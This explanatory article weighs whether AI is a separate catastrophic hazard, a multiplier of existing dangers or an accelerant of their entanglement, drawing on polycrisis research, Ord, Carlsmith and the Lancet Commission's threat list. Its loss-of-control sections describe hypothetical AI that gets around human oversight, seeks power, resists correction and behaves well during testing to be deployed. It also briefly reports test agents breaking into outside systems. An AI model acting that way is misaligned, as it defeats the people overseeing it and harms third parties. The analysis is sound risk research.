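# AI in Systemic Risk Analysis: Separate Hazard, Multiplier of Existing Crises, or Accelerant of Their Entanglement

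## What analysts mean by a hazard, a multiplier and an accelerant

Systemic risk analysis studies how trouble in one part of a connected system spreads until it impairs the whole. The familiar example is a banking crisis, in which one firm fails, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and businesses that never dealt with the first firm lose their credit. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to climate, food, energy, public health and international security, and to how a crisis in one of these fields sets off a crisis in another. Artificial intelligence is a more recent addition, and analysts disagree on how to classify it. Some treat it as a separate catastrophic hazard, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Others call it a multiplier, which worsens existing dangers. Still others call it an accelerant, which makes crises set one another off more readily or faster.

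A single event can be a hazard, a multiplier and an accelerant. Suppose two countries are at war in winter, and the intelligence service of one uses an AI system to find a flaw in the other's grid-control software and write the code that exploits it. Substations trip across several provinces. Hospitals switch to generators, water pumps stop, card payments fail, and within two days people are leaving the cities for the border.

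An analyst who classes this as an AI hazard points to the software as the source of the damage. It found the flaw and wrote the weapon, and it could do so again in peacetime, for a criminal gang, or on nobody's orders if its operators lost control of it. A specialist in war is more likely to see a multiplier, because the two sides were already attacking each other's infrastructure and human hackers could have gone after the grid. The AI system made the attack cheaper, larger and more likely to work. Someone who studies cascading crises will focus on what followed the blackout, as a military crisis became an energy crisis, then a health crisis and a refugee crisis, in forty-eight hours. That analyst asks whether AI accelerated the spread, perhaps because the attack hit many substations at once, or because automated trading and automated rumours spread the shock before anyone could contain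 it.

These analysts all have their facts right, but they make different comparisons. Analysts who call AI a hazard compare a world with the AI system and no war to a world with neither. Analysts who call it a multiplier compare the same war with and without AI. Analysts who call it an accelerant take the severity of each crisis as given and ask whether one would have led to the next without AI.

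### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists split risk into three components. A hazard is an event or process that can cause harm directly, such as an earthquake, a pathogen or, here, a piece of attack code. Exposure is the people and things in its path: the towns on the grid, the hospitals in those towns. Vulnerability is whatever weakness lets the hazard do more harm once it arrives, such as control software that nobody has patched or a hospital with six hours of diesel. Writers often set this out as a product:

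Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The equation is schematic, because nobody measures the three factors on scales that can be multiplied. It does show that risk is zero if any one of them is zero. A power grid with many security flaws in its software but no connection to outside networks is highly vulnerable and hardly exposed to a remote attack.

AI can contribute to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Attack code written with AI is a hazard. A utility that connects old controllers to the internet so that an AI system can balance the load increases its exposure. A hospital that hands triage to one AI service and lets its staff forget the manual procedure becomes more vulnerable, even if no malfunction of the service ever hurts anyone directly. The label "AI as a hazard" covers only the first of these cases, and much of what people say about AI as a multiplier is about vulnerability.

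Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew a related line for the very worst outcomes in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His subject is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent tyranny. Some things could bring that about directly. Others only make it more likely, and Ord named these existential risk factors. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the definition in a line: a risk factor raises the probability of existential catastrophe, and a security factor lowers it. In symbols, that is a difference between two conditional probabilities:

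Δ = Pr(X | F) − Pr(X | not F)

X is an existential catastrophe within some period, such as the next century. F is the presence of the factor, such as a war between great powers. Pr means "the probability of", and the upright bar means "given". The first term is the probability of catastrophe in a century with such a war, the second is the probability in a century without one, and Δ (delta) is the difference between them. F is a risk factor if Δ is above zero and a security factor if Δ is below zero.

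Suppose the probability is 10 per cent with a great-power war and 6 per cent without one, so that Δ is 4 percentage points. The prospect of war adds less than this to humanity's present risk, because the war may never happen. If its chance is one in four, it adds a quarter of 4 points, or 1 point. For a factor that comes in degrees, such as tension between states, one would compare the probability at today's level with the probability at the lowest achievable level. The definition also requires F to cause the rise in probability. The two probabilities would also differ for a symptom that merely accompanies the real cause, but removing the symptom would not lower the risk.

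The subtraction alone doesn't show how AI adds to the risk. Δ would be above zero if an AI system killed everyone without help from any other danger, but also if it made nuclear war more likely. Ord's separation of direct risks from risk factors distinguishes these cases. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four writers produced for a red-teaming exercise, counts that separation among the book's strengths. The post gives the example of a nuclear exchange, which might not itself be an existential catastrophe but could leave humanity more vulnerable to others. It objects, however, that Ord's chapter contains no agreed procedure for settling disputes over which risk to put first. One person might put AI first because its raw probability is highest and no warning shots may precede it, while another might put nuclear war first because it could come sooner and is also a serious risk factor.

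The ordinary sense of "multiplier" is broader than Ord's term. An AI tool that doubled the amount of bank fraud would multiply an existing danger but barely change the probability of existential catastrophe.

### Where "threat multiplier" and "accelerant" come from

The terms "multiplier" and "accelerant" came to the AI debate from climate security, the study of how a changing climate affects war and political order. A report from CNA (2007), a nonprofit national security research organisation in Virginia, described climate change as a "threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's least stable places. A board of eleven retired American generals and admirals backed the report, after briefings from climate scientists and intelligence officers.

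The board argued that climate change threatens security by further weakening weak states. Food production falls, disease spreads, clean water grows scarce and large populations move, all in places where governments already have what the report calls a "thin margin for survival". As these governments weaken, internal conflict and extremism follow. In the terms of the previous section, this is mostly an argument about vulnerability. The board also observed that conventional threats involve a single entity acting at a particular time, whereas climate change could produce many chronic conditions across the world in the same period. General Gordon Sullivan, the board's chairman, drew on his experience of the Cold War, when the task was to stop one catastrophic and improbable act. He thought damage from climate change was close to inevitable unless people acted.

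The same report also treated climate change as a hazard, before describing it as a multiplier. It warned of sustained natural and humanitarian disasters far larger than those seen at the time, and recommended that the next Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's four-yearly strategy document, address the military's ability to respond. Senators John Warner and Hillary Clinton added language on the subject to the defence authorisation act for 2008.

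The February 2010 review, the first in the series to address climate change directly, used a different word. In the passage quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010), climate change "may act as an accelerant of instability or conflict" and so burden civilian institutions and armed forces around the world. The evidence suggests that the Pentagon had not changed its theory. The next review, in the text that the Center for Climate & Security (2014) reproduced, returned to the older phrase, calling the effects of climate change "threat multipliers" that would aggravate poverty, environmental degradation, political instability and social tensions. CNA's board reconvened that year and, as IISD (2014) reported, chose a third word, "catalyst". The ideas of a multiplier and an accelerant had already appeared together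 in Wilson Center's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), a summary of an event at which three of the retired generals discussed their findings. One sentence of it describes climate change as producing "multiplier effects" and "accelerating traditional security threats".

In climate security, "multiplier" and "accelerant" were nearly synonyms, and both meant that climate change worsens problems that have other causes. Using them to distinguish two roles for AI requires separate definitions. From here on, a multiplier raises the probability or severity of a danger that exists without it. An accelerant strengthens or speeds up the causal links between crises, whether or not it worsens any individual crisis. The fullest account of those links comes from research on polycrisis.

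### How crises become entangled

The French theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and the word came into wide use after the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2023. Critics called it a buzzword, or pointed out that crises have always intersected. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) set out to define it precisely. They define a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly damages humanity's prospects. The crises must affect one another strongly enough that their joint harm differs from, and usually exceeds, the sum of the harms each would have caused separately.

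The model starts with one system, such as world finance or the food supply. Stresses such as widening inequality, rising debt and a warming climate build up in it slowly, over years or decades. Triggers, such as a price spike, an uprising or a large bankruptcy, unfold over days or months and are mostly unpredictable. A crisis occurs when a trigger combines with accumulated stress to push the system suddenly out of its usual equilibrium, seriously harming many people. In the model's analogy, the system is a ball resting in a basin. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a push that would once have left the ball inside now sends it over the rim. A crisis requires both trigger and stress, which is why the diagram joins them with a multiplication sign.

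Their worked example is the financial crisis of 2008–09. The stresses were a growing worldwide trade in opaque securities built on overvalued housing, and the tight interdependence of the big financial institutions that all held them. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger, and a cascade of defaults followed. The crisis ended when central banks rescued the major commercial banks, cut interest rates and put large amounts of money into national economies. The world economy then settled into a new equilibrium of weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until Covid-19.

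Under this definition, a near miss is not a crisis. Lawrence and colleagues say the Cuban Missile Crisis was only an acute risk of a crisis, because the harm never came. Other scholars of polycrisis prefer to date a crisis from when the danger rises, because decisions can still avert the harm then. The choice of definition matters for AI because much of the argument concerns harms that have not happened.

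To get from one system to several, the authors list six kinds of link and illustrate each of them without AI.

| Link between systems | Example from Lawrence and colleagues |
|---|---|
| One stress weighs on two systems | An ageing population strains both health care and the economy |
| One trigger hits two systems | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the sanctions that followed, set off crises in energy and in food |
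| Stresses worsen each other | Hunger takes money that poor families would spend on education or enterprise, and their poverty then deepens the hunger |
| A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | Climate heating disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, until a virus crosses over |
| A crisis in one system feeds the stresses or triggers of another | Covid-19 deepened inequality, and government spending in response set off inflation |
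| Two crises alter each other's course | A security crisis draws attention and money from climate action, and climate damage sharpens conflict over resources |

These combine into three broad pathways. Common stresses weaken several systems at once, so that they fail at about the same time even if none affects another. In domino effects, a crisis in one place leads to a crisis in the next. Feedbacks are circular, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and overwhelmed hospitals let the pandemic spread. This scheme comes from ecology, where Rocha and colleagues found the same patterns when they compared thirty kinds of abrupt ecosystem change.

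The 2008–09 financial crisis combined with constraints on the supply of oil and long-standing stresses in food production, and together they caused bankruptcies, jumps in food prices and political unrest around the world. This interaction makes the episode a polycrisis and more than a banking crash. Lawrence and colleagues identify the interaction but do not trace every causal link in it.

The article treats feedback as the greatest concern because a loop can escalate faster than the institutions meant to stop it can respond. One such loop begins with economic turmoil, which gives populist leaders grievances to exploit and a chance to gain power. Those leaders weaken the rule of law and pull the national economy away from the world economy. This causes more turmoil, which they blame on foreigners. The article includes Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka among its examples. It says feedback can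 also occasionally dampen a crisis. For example, if a stock market crash knocked out communications, herd selling might slow.

They concede that today is not the first polycrisis, and count the oil shocks of the 1970s as another. What they think is new is the density of connection, along with the scale of damage to the Earth's physical and ecological systems. Air freight grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020, and internet use went from almost nobody to 60 per cent of the world's population. These figures show that there are more channels for a shock to travel along. They do not measure how often shocks travel, and the authors describe scientific understanding of the links between crises as shallow. They offer the six kinds of link as a grammar for forming hypotheses, which seems the right weight to put on them. (The institute also has a tool with a confusingly similar name. The Cascade Institute's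 *Polycrisis Core Model* explores which combinations of conditions in different global systems could hold together in 2040, and it is not the stress-and-trigger model.)

When Lawrence and colleagues write that crises are accelerating, they mean that crises are coming more often. They call it amplification when each crisis is larger. In this report, an accelerant is something that acts on the links between crises. The nearest idea in their article is synchronisation, the tendency of crises in separate systems to arrive together. They illustrate it with metronomes on a sliding platform, which start out of step and end up ticking in unison because the platform carries each one's motion to the rest. An accelerant would make the platform slide more easily. The article has one entry on AI, which it describes as an upheaval in the world's information system with unclear consequences.

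### Two meanings of systemic risk

Polycrisis research grew partly out of work on systemic risk, which in the older sense is the danger that a disruption spreads from one part of a system to all of it, and perhaps into a neighbouring system. Lawrence and colleagues keep this idea but change three things. They define a polycrisis as harm already under way rather than harm that might come. A polycrisis must also involve several systems, whereas a systemic risk generally begins in one or two. Finally, they attribute complexity to the systems themselves and treat the risks as a product of it.

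The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents. The Act's test is based on a model's power and reach, and doesn't require failures to spread from one system to another. A model that gave a terrorist usable help with a pathogen would pose a systemic risk under the Act even if it didn't disrupt finance, energy or food supply. Conversely, a thousand small trading programs that all sold at the same moment could bring down a market. A banking supervisor would call that systemic risk, but none of the programs would come close to the Act's category. This report uses the older meaning of "systemic risk" except when discussing the Act.

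### The three roles in one formula

A formula helps to keep the roles apart. It is this reference's own device, a bookkeeping aid that none of the works above uses:

R = h + m·P + c·J

R is the total risk over a fixed period, in a unit such as expected deaths. P is the risk from existing crises, such as a war or an epidemic, each acting alone. J is the added risk from crises setting one another off, which would disappear if each crisis stayed inside its own system. Both P and J refer to a world without AI. AI's own hazard, h, is the harm it would do if no other crisis were in progress. The multiplier m is the factor by which AI scales P, and c is the factor by which it scales J.

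Without AI, h is zero and m and c both equal 1, so that R is simply P + J. Subtract that from the full expression and what remains is AI's contribution:

h + (m − 1)·P + (c − 1)·J

Those who see AI as a separate hazard in effect hold that h makes up most of this sum. Those who see it as a multiplier put most of the weight on the middle term, and those who see it as an accelerant put it on the last. All three terms can be above zero at once. The later discussion of priorities covers what each position implies for spending, which depends on the sizes of P and J as well as on m and c.

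Analysts can now divide up the harm from the wartime blackout without counting any of it twice. Damage that human hackers would have done anyway belongs to P. Whatever AI added to the blackout itself is captured by m. If AI also made the blackout spread more readily to hospitals, banks and border crossings, the extra harm is captured by c. Only harm that the same AI system would have caused in peacetime counts towards h.

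The formula leaves out a great deal, including feedback between its terms. A war that AI has made worse is more likely to spill over into other systems, so a rise in m will tend to raise the last term too. Crises can also affect the risk from AI, since a government at war may deploy AI systems that it would have tested for longer in peacetime. The split between P and J is artificial, because interacting crises change one another's character as well as adding to the total. And if R is a probability instead of an amount of harm, adding the terms overstates the total. If two independent dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring is 19 per cent, not 20.

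R also describes only one period, with m and c fixed, although AI systems change from month to month and the stresses in the Cascade Institute's model take decades to build. A small effect on a slow stress could eventually matter more than a large effect on this year's crises, and a single-period sum would not show this.

The parameters m and c count AI's benefits only net of its harms. AI that helped grid operators spot intrusions, or epidemiologists catch an outbreak early, would push m below 1, and better warning across sectors could do the same for c. But an m of 1 might mean either that AI has no effect on existing dangers or that it does much good and much harm in equal amounts. The difference matters to anyone who could encourage the good and restrain the harm. Benefits unrelated to risk, such as cheaper goods or new mathematics, are not counted.

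## The case for AI as a catastrophic hazard of its own

Calling AI a hazard is a claim about h, the harm it would do with no other crisis in progress. Many fears about AI do little to support that claim. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could end humanity, describes three ways AI might lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it to wage more destructive wars. It could advance fields such as the life sciences faster than anyone can understand or govern them. Or people could build an artificial general intelligence, a system that plans and acts for itself better than any human, and then lose control of it. War and biotechnology are already dangerous without AI, so only loss of control is clearly a hazard of AI's own. The review also links loss of control most directly to extinction. Even without hating people, such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle,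 get around it, and remake the environment without regard for whether anyone survived.

### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful statement of this fear. Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they have a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain by holding power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

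Almost any objective is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off. A system that plans well towards an objective slightly different from the one its designers intended therefore has a reason to acquire money and computing power and to resist correction, almost regardless of what the objective is. This is usually called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith divides the argument that this will lead to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

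| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, over a trillion dollars of damage) | 65% |
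| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probability that all six hold is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is about 5 per cent. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Much of the dispute is about the third premise, which requires only that safe systems be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to sell. Carlsmith argues that developers shape a system's objectives indirectly, by rewarding its behaviour, and that a strategically aware system could behave well during testing because good behaviour gets it deployed. A firm that is behind its rivals may also release a system it only half trusts. Sceptics answer that developers could avoid giving systems long-range objectives, and that firms have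 a commercial reason to fix the problem early because customers do not want software that disobeys them.

The fifth premise is about whether people would stop the process once it had started. A trillion-dollar accident would be hard to ignore, and Carlsmith's 40 per cent leaves better-than-even odds that the response would work. (In 2026 AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations, but the damage was nowhere near that scale.)

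Splitting an outcome into six stages and multiplying their probabilities can also make the total too low. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people hesitate to put any single stage near 100 per cent, and that the outcome could arrive by a path that skips a stage. When Open Philanthropy collected reviewers' own estimates, Soares gave a figure above 77 per cent and the philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 per cent. Estimates this far apart give little reason to rely on the 5 per cent figure. The list of premises is more useful, because people who disagree about the risk can use it to find which premise they dispute.

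### AI's own row in the table

A year before Carlsmith, Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose objectives conflict with humanity's, had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he broke the one in ten down into a roughly 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, an 80 per cent chance that they stay in charge of their future.

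Ord's total for all causes was one in six, and AI made up more than half of it. He warned that any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* gives the one in six as 16.67 per cent, which suggests a precision he never claimed. His estimate predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest, but it listed AI as a separate risk in the same table as asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war.

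An official American assessment used the same layout four years later. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for assessing risks that could set back civilisation worldwide or end it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out the work at the research organisation RAND. Their *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI alongside five other hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and rapid and severe climate change. Although AI has its own entry, they considered both that it might disempower humanity and that it might amplify nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

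### How the Lancet Commission chose seventeen threats

The largest recent exercise of this kind comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 specialists convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*. The commission presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle.

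AI was a late addition to the Commission's agenda. When IHME (2022) announced the Commission, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass and drug-resistant infections, and left room for "other prominent health threats that emerge". A later UNFPA page lists AI among the themes under consideration. By the time CSIS published *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with the co-chair, malicious use of AI was a "wildcard" that the Commission had to take into account.

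The commissioners define a threat broadly, as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can address. According to Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), they reviewed hundreds of candidates by the size of the expected harm, the availability of data for modelling, and whether governments could realistically prevent or reduce the harm. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that a threat had to account for the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life by 2100, or have the potential to cause human extinction. Besides malicious AI and nuclear conflict, the seventeen threats include obesity, smoking, natural pandemics, conventional war, income inequality, low educational attainment and cuts in health aid.

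The Commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. This lets the Commission put smoking and nuclear war on one scale, although the commissioners say they are not ranking the threats. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes how they sort the threats into a pyramid with three tiers: possible causes of extinction by 2100, threats of more than a billion DALYs, and the wider range of health risks.

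Only malicious AI and nuclear conflict are in the extinction tier. Nuclear war could cause extinction through famine. Particles in the upper atmosphere would block sunlight, harvests would fail, and people in countries far from the fighting would starve. UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100* attributes the extinction risk from AI to biological weapons that people create with AI's help. The Commission considers both events unlikely.

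The list's cutoff date of 2100 also helps determine which hazards it includes. Mouzo (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and the malicious use of artificial intelligence* that the Commission warns climate change could become an extinction-level danger in the centuries ahead, which is too late for the list.

AI fits the selection rules awkwardly. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* quotes the commissioners' acknowledgement that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has happened, so there is little to model from. The commissioners left out mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise, because they thought it was too early to include it. If the test is available data, it isn't obvious why AI qualifies and mirror life doesn't. Infobae's version of the rule suggests that extinction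 potential might be enough on its own, but biologists who worry about mirror life think it could cause extinction too.

### What the 10.4 billion figure measures

The Commission estimates that policy might avoid about 10.4 billion DALYs (healthy years of life lost) from malicious use of AI by 2100. For each threat, the commissioners compared a plausible worst scenario for 2025 to 2100 with a plausible best one and took the difference in probability-weighted healthy years lost. Losses that no policy could prevent appear in both scenarios and cancel out, so the figure is not a forecast of total damage.

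Climate change illustrates the method. NDTV reports a best case of about 1.8 degrees Celsius of warming and a worst case of 4.4 degrees, with a difference of 1.89 billion DALYs between them. For nuclear conflict, Correio do Estado's *Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana* gives about 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths. A war that ended humanity would kill about eight billion people, so the 133 million figure must be an average across possible futures, most of which don't include such a war.

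The AI figure must be an average of the same sort, though the launch text gives only the general method, not the probabilities behind this entry. A rough calculation, which is not the Commission's, suggests how large they might be. The nuclear figures work out at about 70 DALYs per death, so the death of everyone alive today would amount to about 560 billion DALYs. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by just under 2 percentage points would then avert an average of 10.4 billion DALYs.

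10.4 billion ÷ 560 billion ≈ 0.019

The real calculation surely includes disasters short of extinction, which would lower the implied chance of extinction. But the total depends heavily on a small probability that nobody can observe. A policy that lowered this probability by 0.1 percentage points would avert about 560 million DALYs, below the Commission's threshold of a billion. A ten-point reduction would avert 56 billion.

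The Commission worked with forecasters on this probability, and CNN quotes the report as finding "wide divergence" in their estimates of an AI-related catastrophe. Estimates also diverged in an earlier tournament on existential risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. The median specialist in AI risk put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. In the rough calculation above, eliminating that risk would save about 17 billion DALYs using the specialists' figure and about 2 billion using the superforecasters'.

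CNN also notes that 10.4 billion is close to the totals for obesity and natural pandemics. The evidence behind these totals differs greatly. Data show that overweight and obesity are rising in every country. Pandemics are rarer, and *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* acknowledges that IHME's models of such irregular events need improvement. Still, their frequency can be estimated with extreme value theory, which uses the largest events on record to calculate how often events at least as large will occur. It puts the chance of another pandemic at least as large as Covid-19 at 2 to 3 per cent a year, or between 78 and 90 per cent over 75 years at a constant rate. AI has no comparable record of past events, while nuclear war has at least a partial one. The Commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010.

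Counting DALYs only up to 2100 also leaves out most of what concerned Ord. If humanity died out in 2090, the count would cover little beyond the people alive at the time and none of the generations that would have followed. Giving possible extinctions a separate tier partly corrects for this.

### How much of the entry is AI's own hazard

Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the pathways in the Commission's AI entry include the design of biological weapons, autonomous nuclear weapons, and ransomware attacks on health-care and financial institutions around the world. The last is loss of control to an artificial general intelligence that acts on its own and doesn't share human goals. The commissioners describe such a system forming subgoals that lead to "the seeking of human disempowerment or elimination". They think the danger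 is greatest if it gets into financial networks, key infrastructure or physical equipment.

The main objection to a separate AI entry is that most of this list describes a multiplier. States and terrorists sought biological weapons long before chatbots, nuclear arsenals have existed since the 1940s, and criminals were attacking hospitals with ransomware before AI could write the code. Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning* describes the entry as covering AI's power to "amplify other catastrophic risks", which is close to the definition of a multiplier. The Commission may also be double counting. Its list of ways a nuclear conflict could begin includes "AI deployment of nuclear weapons", so the same launch could come under either of its two extinction threats.

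Supporters of a separate entry can contest part of this. Suppose a small group wants to release a pathogen in peacetime but cannot make one until an AI system guides its members through the laboratory work. Bioterrorism was already a danger, but this attack would not have been possible without AI, and no other crisis was in progress, so it would be fair to count the harm towards h. If the group could have made the pathogen without AI, and AI only saved it some months, AI is better described as a multiplier. There has so far been only one randomised trial, with novices in a laboratory, to help show how often AI supplies the missing skill.

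Loss of control is a stronger reason to list AI as a separate hazard. Carlsmith's six premises involve capable systems, developers with reasons to deploy them and a failure to get the objectives right, all of which could occur without a war, an epidemic or a recession. A system out of control would do its damage through banks, power grids and laboratories that people had left open to it, but that does not disqualify it as a separate hazard. Earthquakes are classed as hazards even though they kill mostly through the collapse of badly built houses.

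AI could also do direct harm without anything going out of control. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* argues that machines able to do most human work would cause widespread unemployment, and that unemployment is known to damage health. AI would cause this harm by itself, without malice or an earlier crisis, though it would be far less severe than extinction.

The reply creates a problem for the Lancet entry as it stands, because a system outside everyone's control isn't being misused in the ordinary sense. "Malicious use" is therefore the wrong name for the pathway that best justifies listing AI separately. UNN's account also ties the extinction risk to biological weapons, so a large part of the 10.4 billion DALYs may come from AI making an older danger worse. If so, the total can't serve as an estimate of h, though it could still be a fair estimate of the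 healthy years at stake in AI policy, which is closer to what the Commission set out to measure.

Supporters also argue, on practical grounds, that a separate entry gives the risk an owner and a budget. A health ministry prepares for epidemics and a defence ministry for war, but loss of control is not obviously the job of either. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, contrasts it with climate change, which after forty years has a scientific panel, a treaty, compulsory company disclosures and hundreds of billions of dollars. For loss of control, it finds a handful of underfunded national AI safety institutes. Lists like the Commission's can influence funding directly because, according to Arab48, the project aims to turn its findings into an investment map for governments and donors. Research agendas have a similar influence. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus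 2026* (2026), a statement of priorities for AI safety research, gives the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own heading, separate from the effects of AI on society.

This is a good reason to name someone responsible, but it isn't evidence that the hazard is large. A danger also doesn't need to be classed as a separate hazard to get official attention. The Pentagon's main strategy document, for example, included climate change as something that worsens other threats. A government could make one official responsible for loss of control and still leave AI-assisted bioweapons to its biosecurity office, which already employs people who understand pathogens.

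## The case for AI as a multiplier of existing dangers

The multiplier view is a claim about m, the factor by which AI scales dangers that would exist without it. The claim can hold even if AI is not very intelligent and nobody loses control of it. The software that picks posts for a social media feed could be enough if it made people less willing to accept a vaccine in the next pandemic.

### Risk without artificial general intelligence

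A few months before the release of ChatGPT, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) hypothesized in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that effects of AI that researchers had already documented could make nuclear war, pandemics and other known routes to existential catastrophe more likely. In their view, researchers who studied the everyday harms of AI, such as biased software and online disinformation, seldom connected them to human survival, while those who studied human survival worried mostly about machines at least as intelligent as people. They adopted Ord's idea of an existential risk factor and included anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe. They defined near-term AI as systems that already exist or that developers have a clear path to building and deploying.

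The argument begins with two broad effects: AI shifts power among states, corporations and citizens, and it changes what people know and whom they believe. A diagram then shows arrows from these effects to the sources of existential risk.

| Route | What AI changes | Danger it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Rival states hurry their AI projects, skimp on safety and neglect other problems | Unaligned AI, and any danger that needs money and attention |
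| Great-power war | Competition over AI and cyberattacks raise tension between states | Nuclear and biological weapons |
| Malicious use | Tools for molecular biology help people design pathogens | Engineered pandemics |
| Collective behaviour | Social media algorithms spread falsehoods and polarise voters | Pandemics and climate change |
| Lobbying | Technology firms gain influence over the governments that regulate them | Any danger that needs competent government |
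| Surveillance | States can watch their citizens far more closely | Permanent repressive rule |
| Emissions | Training large models uses a lot of energy | Climate change |

The collective-behaviour route can involve a long chain of effects. Social media companies train their algorithms to maximise the time people spend on the site. Anger holds attention, so the algorithms promote posts that make people angry, many of them misleading. Readers become polarised and trust their governments less. This makes a pandemic harder to control, because quarantines, masks and vaccines work only if most people go along with them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the vaccine conspiracy theories that circulated during Covid-19. They add that polarised voters elect legislators who won't compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws about any existential risk.

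Each step is plausible, but the whole chain is less likely than any one of its steps. If each of four steps followed from the one before only half the time, the chain would be complete one time in sixteen. The paper gives no such probabilities and says that adding them would be difficult and speculative.

Some routes fit the word "multiplier" better than others. Permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, so a surveillance system that made it possible would be closer to a hazard. The emissions route does multiply an existing danger, but probably only slightly. The paper cites an estimate that training one language model released about 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. Training runs have become much larger since then, but the entire technology industry produced only 3 to 3.6 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases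 in 2020, and AI accounted for a fraction of that.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that rivalry between states deserves the most research, because it acts on five of the six sources of risk in their diagram. They rightly call such comparisons "speculative at best", because the arrows don't show how large each effect is, and one large effect could outweigh five trivial ones. In the diagram, cybersecurity has no direct arrow to any catastrophe and contributes to risk only by raising tension between states. Four years later, another group of analysts gave cybersecurity a much larger role.

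### How AI acts on threat, vulnerability and consequence

That group worked at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the Manhattan Project. The federation's *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on six roundtables and a series of briefings, and more than 300 people took part in the project. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about superintelligence, funded the work, though the views are the federation's own. A later federation blog post, *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), sums up the position by saying that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". Changes in speed and scale fit the description of AI as a multiplier, while changes in how risks interact are closer to the effect of an accelerant.

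The analysis rests on a formula that American security agencies have used for years:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the actors who might do harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the same as in disaster research. Consequence is the harm that follows, including how far it spreads and how people react. The main difference from the disaster research version is that the danger comes from an adversary instead of an event such as an earthquake.

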